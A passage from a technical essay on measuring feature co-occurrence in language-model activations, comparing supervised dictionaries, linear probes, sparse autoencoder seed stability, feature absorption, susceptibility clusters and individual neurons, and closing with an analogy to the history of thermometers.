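u(Mary) = E[x | answer is Mary] − E[x]

that is, the average activation over prompts with that answer minus the average over all prompts. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary by intervening in the model:

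- They replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked that the model still preferred the right name.
- They removed the reconstruction and kept only what it had missed, to see whether performance collapsed.
- They edited an attribute, for instance by subtracting the "Mary" direction and adding another name's, and compared the model's prediction with its prediction for a prompt that really contained the other name.

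The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, while SAEs trained on ordinary web text did poorly. Among SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, plain L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations well but were much worse for editing, and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. The experimenters set K to 3 because they knew that three attributes applied to every prompt, an advantage they would not have with ordinary text.

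The interventions give evidence that the model's computation depends on these attributes, which labelled text alone cannot show. But the dictionary can't measure how often the attributes occur together, because its units fire exactly when the labels apply, and the experimenters decided how to combine names when they wrote the prompts.

Later work covers long lists of concepts instead of one task. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, trained supervised dictionaries about as large as an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and 9B. In tests on 500 concepts per layer, a simple difference in means detected the concepts best, and SAEs were not competitive. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves some units for labelled concepts and leaves 10,000 or 100,000 others to represent the rest of the activation. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) removes the encoder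 and fits a predefined concept structure to prompts for an image generator. That structure determines, before training starts, which units fire together.

### When a probe learns the partner

The averages behind a supervised dictionary depend on co-occurrence. Let u and v be the directions of concepts A and B, and suppose everything else is unrelated to A. Then

E[x | A] − E[x | not A] = u + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] v

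The bracket is zero only if B is equally common with and without A. An experimenter who writes the prompts can make this true, but it won't hold in ordinary text. In the example where the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%, the bracket for the child is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so the child's direction includes two thirds of the parent's direction.

Logistic regression can avoid some of this, but often doesn't. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised or criticized the service. In 90% of the training examples, the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which crowd workers had changed only the opinion of the food, and measured how far the service score moved as a share of the gap between good and bad service. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically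 tied for the best accuracy, the shift ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing only the person's gender shifted the score by 0.09 to 0.42.

The training set caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to sentiment, while words like "not" are about twice as common in negative reviews. When Klein made first-person writing and negation each match the sentiment in 90% of training examples, the probes relied on first-person writing at least as much as on negation. With balanced training data, the average shift nearly vanished except in the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service overlap strongly.

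A shift in the score does not always make the count wrong. If the score is 1 for the concept plus 0.6 for its partner, a threshold of 0.8 counts the concept perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 also counts every text that contains only the partner. Both thresholds have almost the same accuracy on correlated data, because few texts there contain only the partner. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed how accurate a probe can be when it learns from context alone. They trained probes for objects in photographs using only photographs that lacked the object but that an earlier probe had mistaken for it. These probes still had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for normal ones.

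#### A worked case

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M activations to separate professors from nurses in *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in both professions, the classifier's output matched the profession in 61.9% of cases and the gender in 87.4%. Its lowest accuracy in any of the four groups by profession and gender was 24.4%. These figures imply that it labelled as nurses nearly all of the female nurses, about three quarters of the female professors and only about a quarter of the male nurses.

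Being a nurse and being a woman are unrelated in this test set, so the true φ is 0, but φ between the classifier's "nurse" label and actual gender is 0.75. A separate probe for "woman" would make the estimate worse, because it would have the same training labels as the "nurse" probe. The two probes would be identical and would always fire together.

The remedy is to train on balanced groups and then count on natural text. Balanced training removes the association from the probe but leaves it in the text being counted. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it raised the match with profession to 93.0% and lowered the match with gender to 49.4%, about what guessing would give. To see the effect on a natural count, suppose a collection has as many professors as nurses, and women make up 91% of the nurses and 15% of the professors. (Klein reports these shares for nurses and surgeons in *Bias in Bios*.)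 Applying each classifier's error rates gives these values of φ between "nurse" and "woman":

| | Balanced collection | Natural collection |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on male professors and female nurses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Classifier trained on balanced groups | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| The same, corrected for its error rates | −0.01 | 0.75 |

The balanced classifier underestimates the natural association because it still makes errors, but the simple correction works because those errors are nearly unrelated to gender. The same correction would fail for the other classifier, whose errors depend on gender.

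Balancing does not always have to be exact. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probes for concepts such as sentiment and topic clearly outperformed SAEs and held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed about 0.5. Balanced examples are sometimes unavailable, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* also repaired its biased classifier without any, by inspecting the 67 SAE features that the classifier depended on and removing 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. This reduced the classifier's match with gender to 54.0%. Because this repair relies on the SAE, the repaired classifier cannot serve as an independent check on SAE counts.

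#### Strict hierarchies

In a strict hierarchy, one of the four groups is empty, because no token is "short" without starting with S. Researchers can still keep each probe from learning the other feature by training the probe for "starts with S" on text without the word "short", and the probe for "short" only on words that start with S. The other feature is then constant in each training set, so the bracket in the formula is zero. After training, researchers can run both probes on all the text.

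If the S probe fires on "short", the information is present there in the same form as in other S-words. The probe can therefore detect information that a latent silenced by absorption does not register. Probes cannot show which of the two dictionaries for a hierarchy is correct, however. Both produce identical activations, so every probe gives the same result for both.

### New combinations and inference on each input

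The S probe in this design has to classify a combination that was absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that superposition makes this risky for probes and SAE encoders alike. Even if a model represents every feature as a direction, a linear probe may not be able to read each one reliably. If two features with values z₁ and z₂ have unit-length directions with a cosine of ρ, measuring the activation along the first direction gives z₁ + ρz₂ instead of z₁. A probe can learn to tilt its direction to cancel this interference, but only for the features that accompanied its concept in training.

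The difficulty grows with the number of features active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear reading needs more dimensions than nonlinear reading. For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear probes need about 20,000 dimensions and sparse recovery about 920. Many language models have around 4,096. These figures leave out constant factors and are for reading all the features, so a probe for one strong, common feature may work well in far fewer dimensions.

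The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each activation. With a fixed dictionary D, the solver looks for the weights f ≥ 0 that minimise

½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The solver starts from zero and improves all the weights together over many small steps. If an early step attributes one direction's contribution to another, later steps can correct the error. The solver also uses no information about which features usually occur together, except what shaped the dictionary.

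To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial data in which one feature appeared with only half of the others during training and with the other half in the test. The task was to tell whether that feature was strongly active. With the true dictionary, the solver was right about 97% of the time with 50 to 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned from the data, it scored 92% on up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Beyond 500 features, the learned dictionary deteriorated and the probe did better. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, and more training data didn't close their gap.

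On Gemma-2-2B, a logistic classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy with the solver's weights as inputs, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with TopK latents. The method therefore runs on real activations, but it improves only slightly on ordinary probes. The eight datasets contain no combinations held out of training, so the evidence of failure on new combinations still comes from artificial data.

The problem of large dictionaries may be solvable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a similar solver throughout training and added two steps. One re-estimates the weights of the active directions without the sparsity penalty, and the other penalises directions that are very similar and active on the same input. Their method recovered the dictionary and weights almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, with up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. When they instead applied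 a solver to the dictionaries of trained SAEs, it helped only where the dictionary was already good.

In those settings, however, every feature fired independently. The penalty on similar, jointly active directions could cause errors when related features overlap and fire together. A better solver also doesn't remove the preference for composed features. If the dictionary contains a direction for f1 + f2 as well as the two separate ones, an exact solver will use the sum, because it has the lower L1 penalty, and the co-occurrence will be missed. The solver needs a dictionary with the right directions and no extra ones such as f1 + f2.

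### Which concepts get labelled

Probes can supply directions for that dictionary only for concepts that someone has thought of and found examples of. *ConceptScope* (2025), which studies bias in image collections, describes listing a broad range of concepts by hand as laborious, subjective and prone to omission, and uses an SAE instead. Wu and colleagues took their concept list from descriptions of SAE latents, which brings back part of the circularity. Such a list can't include a feature that never received its own latent, however good the probes are.

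The probes' training examples could also inflate co-occurrence counts. An OpenAI model wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so every probe could learn to respond partly to the OpenAI model's style. Two probes that did so would tend to fire together on text in that style, even if their concepts were unrelated. The detection test includes negative examples written by the OpenAI model, which lowers the scores of probes that rely on style but does not remove that reliance.

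Even if the probes are sound, a few hundred concepts may not represent all features, because concept lists generally differ from a random sample in ways that affect co-occurrence statistics. The 113 tasks in Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, came from datasets gathered for other purposes. If the concepts had been chosen at random, the 6,328 pairs they form could give a rough estimate of the share of strongly correlated pairs, even among 134 million. The estimate would be less precise than one from 6,328 independent pairs, because each concept appears in 112 of them.

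The bias toward frequent features is the easiest to see. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the picture, which is sensible for training probes but excludes rare objects. Suppose a model has 1,000 features that each fire on 1% of tokens and 99,000 that each fire on 0.01%, so that about 20 are active per token on average. If people label features in proportion to how often they encounter them, about half of the labeled sample will come from the common group. The sample's average frequency will then be about 0.5%, roughly 25 times the true average, and multiplying it by 100,000 features would give an L0 of about 500 instead of 20.

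Features that have no name can't enter the sample. Zhang and colleagues found a rule that worked on new tokens for only 26% of the latents they tested. Some of the others may be artefacts of the SAE, but if even a modest share correspond to real features, the nameable features are a minority, and we don't know how they differ from the rest. Features with simple names might, for example, depend unusually little on context.

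The lists of concepts come from sources that are already hierarchical. Spelling gives clean labels, but every longer prefix has a shorter one as its parent, and no token has two first letters. WordNet is itself a hierarchy. A sample from either source contains many implications and exclusions because someone organised the concepts that way. Such a sample is useful for measuring how often absorption breaks a known hierarchy, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common hierarchies are.

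Researchers could make the frequency bias correctable by picking tokens at random and having people or a language model list every property they can find in each. A property that occurs on a share p of tokens would then be selected with probability proportional to p, so weighting it by 1/p would remove the bias. In the example with 100,000 features, this would recover the correct average frequency. However, the weighted estimate would depend heavily on a few rare properties, each of which would need enough labels to measure its own p. Properties that nobody can name would still be missing, regardless of the weighting.

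## Agreement between training runs and between methods

Labels and probes can only test concepts that people can name. Comparing SAEs with one another can cover every latent, including those that nobody can describe. If several SAEs trained separately on the same activations give the same co-occurrence statistics, those statistics are unlikely to result from randomness in training, but they could still result from an error that all the SAEs make.

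### Repeating the same training

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each latent to one partner in the other SAE, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine between partners. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The proportion of shared latents was 30% in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% in one with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

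A co-occurrence count involves two latents, so the shared fraction is lower for pairs than for single latents. If 30% of latents are shared, both members are shared in 9% of pairs. If 42% are shared, the figure for pairs is about 18%.

One of the unshared latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its firings well, so the unshared latents are not all noise. The latent paired with it in the second SAE fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single SAE can therefore lack a latent for a property that could have been counted using another SAE trained on the same data.

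Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score is the average cosine between partners' decoder directions, not a share of latents. 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and the rest went down to 0.07. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise this score, and their SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more. Given these differences, the two studies are compatible, even though the 0.80 looks like a much better result.

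Frequent latents were more repeatable. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. A co-occurrence count between rare latents therefore rests on few joint firings and on directions that another seed may not reproduce.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's well before 50 million tokens, so good reconstruction is no evidence that counts based on individual latents would be repeatable.

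The true agreement may be lower still, because the runs probably shared a seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

### Single latents and groups

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest seed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They checked how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared in the other runs, again counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more tokens reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

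Stability carries information about the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Interpretability scores, by contrast, can remain high on models with random weights.

The directions of the unstable latents filled fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and they spanned closely matching subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not explain all of those in GPT-2.

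Where the mechanism applies, the frequency of a single latent depends partly on the seed, but the frequency of the group may not. In the earlier example of a circular feature, the frequency of each latent and the φ between latents depended on how the SAE divided the circle. But with either division, at least one latent in the group fires on the same 10% of tokens.

The groups have to be small to be useful. GPT-2's unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and each SAE had about 1,600 of them, so about three were active on a typical token. A single group containing all of them would be present on almost every token, so its co-occurrence with anything else would mean little.

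Stable latents are the safer choice for counts on single latents. They fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, which gives them about 59% of all firings. If stable and other latents mix at random, about 35% of joint firings involve two stable latents.

### Similar directions, different firings

These studies match latents by direction, whereas co-occurrence depends on when latents fire. A cut-off of 0.7 is too lenient to separate the two dictionaries for one hierarchy. Suppose one SAE has learned the parent f1 and the child f2 correctly, and a second SAE has fully absorbed the parent. In the second SAE, the parent's latent reads the direction f1 − f2 and writes f1, while the child's latent reads f2 and writes f1 + f2. The cosines between the two SAEs are then:

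| | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latents | 0.71 | 1 |
| Child's latents | 1 | 0.71 |

All four values exceed 0.7, so both latents would count as shared. But φ between parent and child is +0.41 in the first SAE and −0.22 in the second.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared how matched latents from different seeds affect a model's output. The experiments used vision models, not language models. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, recorded how the output changed, and repeated this with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

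Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. In the setting where 12% passed, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 still failed. As a check, Li copied the SAEs, keeping every decoder direction but shuffling the encoders. None of those pairs passed, although their decoder cosines were all exactly 1.

Li also gives a formula for how much two latents differ in what they add to the activations:

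error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' values across all tokens, and r is the size of the second latent's values relative to the first's. The error is small only if the latents point the same way and fire on the same tokens with about equal strength.

With a limit of 0.25, this measure would detect the absorption in the example, but through the child's latents rather than the parent's. From the correct SAE to the absorbed one, the parent's latents have c = 1 and ρ = r = 0.87. Their error is exactly 0.25, so they just pass, even though the parent's latent in the absorbed SAE misses every token with the child. The child's latents have c = 0.71, ρ = 1 and r = 1.41, which gives an error of 1, so they fail even though they fire on exactly the same tokens. A more direct test for co-occurrence would compute φ for each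 pair of latents in one SAE and compare it with φ for their partners in the other.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even that test would miss an error that both SAEs share. If both absorb the parent completely, both give a φ of −0.22, which has the wrong sign. This is likely, because absorption lowers the training loss from any starting point. Repeating the training can therefore reveal errors that come from the random start but not from the training objective.

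Song and colleagues propose agreement between runs as a practical stand-in for accuracy. They tested the idea on artificial data, where they could compare the learned directions with the true ones:

| Latents per true feature | Average cosine with the true features | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | About the same |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Agreement never clearly exceeded accuracy, so they describe it as a practical lower bound on accuracy. But these features had no hierarchy, and hierarchy is the case that matters most for co-occurrence. The bound fails in the parent-and-child example, where two absorbing SAEs have an average cosine of 1 with each other but only (1 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.85 with the true features.

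Real SAEs show the same gap between agreement and accuracy. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, latents matched the reference better with every increase in data, but absorption did not steadily decrease, and SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference. Their proof that more data leads to the same latents assumes several conditions, including that all the best solutions of the training problem share the same features, though these need not be the language model's own.

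The most repeatable design may even be one of the more biased. With a similar number of active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 SAE and 9.8% in a TopK SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more repeatable. Yet an optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain a perfect implication between two distinct latents, as Dorrell proved. (Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, perhaps because their average includes the many L1 latents that rarely fire.)

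Selecting stable latents from many runs does not remove a shared bias either. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs and built new SAEs from the ones that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Counts from such SAEs should be more repeatable, but if every run learns the same absorbed child latent, the procedure will select it.

Published SAEs can also share their starting point. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, so similar latents in two of these SAEs are weaker evidence than similar latents in two SAEs trained with different seeds.

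### Estimating error rates without labels

Agreement between detectors can reveal their error rates if their errors are independent given whether the feature is present. Three yes-or-no detectors for the same feature produce one of eight patterns of answers on each token. The frequencies of the patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary. This matches the number of unknowns: the feature's frequency p, three hit rates s and three false-alarm rates r. Two detectors would give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

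The condition is that the detectors' errors are independent once we know whether the feature is present. Write dᵢ = sᵢ − rᵢ for detector i. The covariance of detectors i and j is then

cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p) dᵢdⱼ

and the average product of all three detectors' deviations from their own means is

t = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) d₁d₂d₃

The d's cancel in the ratio

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

The left side can be computed from the counts, and the only unknown on the right is p. Solving for p gives two answers that add up to 1, because swapping "present" and "absent" leaves the data unchanged. The correct answer is the one for which the detectors fire more often when the feature is present. The covariances and average firing rates then give the error rates.

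In *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, Webb and Wells (2024) resolve the same ambiguity by assuming that a test's true-positive and true-negative rates add up to more than 1. They need only one error-prone measurement, such as a heart attack diagnosis, because they also use known risk factors and assume a formula linking these to the true condition.

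SAEs with the same objective break the independence condition. In the usual example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%. Suppose three SAEs all miss the parent whenever the child is present, and each also misses a random 10% of the remaining parent tokens. Each parent latent then fires on 27% of tokens. The method estimates the parent's frequency at 30% instead of the true 40%, because it corrects only the independent misses.

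Replacing one SAE with a better instrument does not help. Suppose the third detector is a probe that finds 95% of parent tokens, with or without the child, and fires on 5% of other tokens:

| | Truth | Estimate from two SAEs and the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's frequency | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hit rate of each SAE | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate of the probe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate of the probe | 0.05 | 0.18 |

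Neither SAE activates on the child's tokens, so the calculation treats the probe's correct detections there as false alarms. The counts fit the method's assumptions perfectly, so nothing in them indicates this error.

Using two SAEs and two probes would show that some errors are shared. Four detectors give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, and no solution would fit them all, because the probes would fire together on the child's tokens more often than the method allows. The poor fit would not show whether the SAEs or the probes share the errors, since probes trained on the same unbalanced examples can also have errors in common.

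Webb and Wells let the error rates depend on other observed variables. This seems well suited to absorption, where the parent latent's misses depend on the child feature. But a fully absorbed parent latent never fires on the child's tokens, so it is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether the parent feature is always missed there or always absent.

### Susceptibility clusters

Methods with different biases might correct one another even if detectors with the same bias cannot. One candidate is the susceptibility, which uses no SAE or sparsity penalty. It measures how one part of a language model responds when a particular token in its context becomes slightly more common in the training data. Researchers estimate it by varying the model's weights slightly around their trained values and recording how that part and the model's error on the token change together.

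In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Each token has a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). Tokens with similar lists formed 510 clusters. The clusters reflect a token's role as well as its spelling. For example, an opening bracket falls into one cluster when it follows a function's name, as in f(x), and into another when it begins an option in a list, as in (a).

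Gordon and colleagues then looked for matching latents in SAEs for a larger model, Pythia-70M. A cluster had a match if some latent fired unusually strongly on its tokens and little on those of randomly selected other clusters. They found a match for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. Because the two methods have little in common, this is better evidence that the matched properties are real than agreement between two SAEs would be. The rate is harder to interpret, because using two different models could lower it and searching the latents of three layers could raise it.

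The clusters do not provide co-occurrence counts. Each token belongs to at most one cluster, so the joint count for any two clusters is always zero. Cluster sizes do not reflect natural frequencies either, because the researchers drew 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile.

They do describe links between positions in a text. In HTML code, for example, clusters for the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag follow one another. Such links are closer to co-occurrence within a passage than to co-occurrence on the same token.

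In the theory behind the method, one token can reflect several patterns at once, and its susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to each. Clustering discards this overlap. Gordon and colleagues suggest that dictionary learning on the susceptibilities may recover more structure in larger models. This could make it possible to count how often patterns occur together, but a sparse dictionary would bring back the pressure toward sparsity that causes absorption, and the method would lose much of its independence from SAEs.

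### Individual neurons

Neurons are part of the language model itself, so recording when they fire requires no SAE either. Cammarata's October 2026 essay is about whether their firings have simple meanings. In the audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

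Nanda objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports the related result that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These results concern what each neuron responds to, not how often two neurons fire together. Researchers could measure that frequency by running text through the model and filling in the same four-cell table used for latents. No SAE objective would affect that table, but it would have other problems.

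A neuron can respond to things related to its main feature. One of Cammarata's examples responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", so a count of its firings would combine all three. Cammarata also allows that low activations serve other purposes to some extent, so the count depends on the threshold. If several neurons jointly represent one concept, correlations between them partly reflect how that concept is spread across neurons. Two neurons may represent something together that neither represents alone. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects combined with one for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world. A count of their joint firings would then be a poor measure of how often pointed objects and socks occur together.

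Neurons may be more useful for checking particular hierarchies. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces which MLP neurons contribute to a model's output. If it found neurons that help the model name the first letter of S-words in general, researchers could check whether those neurons also fire on "short". If the neurons fired and the "starts with S" latent did not, the case for absorption would no longer depend on any SAE. If the neurons did not fire, the result would be less clear, because the model might use other neurons for that word.

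### Measuring without a standard

Researchers disagree about what to aim for when they cannot check a measurement against the truth. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division has more scientific value if it is stable, because other researchers can then replicate findings and reuse interpretations. Consistency is also easier to pursue than truth, since researchers can measure it without knowing the true features. But it cannot be the only goal, because a fixed set of arbitrary directions reused in every run would be perfectly consistent.

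Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the principle that every inference about a model's workings depends on how they were measured. They recommend looking for what stays the same when the conditions change, which may not be the unit the researcher began with. Their example is the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that subspaces can be reproducible when single latents are not.

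Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence narrows the possible explanations to a set that all fit the observations, and that only a new kind of observation can narrow the set further. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Training more seeds would not help choose between the two dictionaries of one hierarchy, just as weighing the filings again would not show which is magnetised. A test that changed the parent without changing the child might help, if the model permits such a change.

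Physicists once faced a similar problem in choosing between thermometers. To check whether the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly with temperature, one must already know the temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes a weaker test that Victor Regnault used in the 1840s, which did not require this knowledge. Regnault required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another when he varied details that should not matter.

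Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, which ruled them out as a standard there. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This agreement was a reason to prefer air, but it did not prove that air expands evenly, because all the air thermometers could have shared an error.

Under Regnault's test, a measurement made with SAEs should not depend on details such as the seed, width or L0. The average firing frequency of latents fails because it changes with the L0. The φ between two latents fails if the matching latents in an SAE with another seed or width have a clearly different φ. Passing would show only that φ is consistent across SAEs, as Regnault found for air thermometers, and not that it is accurate.

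Regnault's test also assumes that the quantity has a single true value, as a body's temperature does at any given time. A circular feature has no single correct division into latents, so two SAEs can give different latent frequencies without either misrepresenting the activations. The test then has to compare something that does not depend on the division, such as how often at least one latent in the group fires.

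Physicists at first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with each other. Thermodynamics later provided a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, which let physicists calculate the air thermometer's small errors. Interpretability researchers do not yet have an agreed definition of a feature that would let them calculate the errors of sparse autoencoders.
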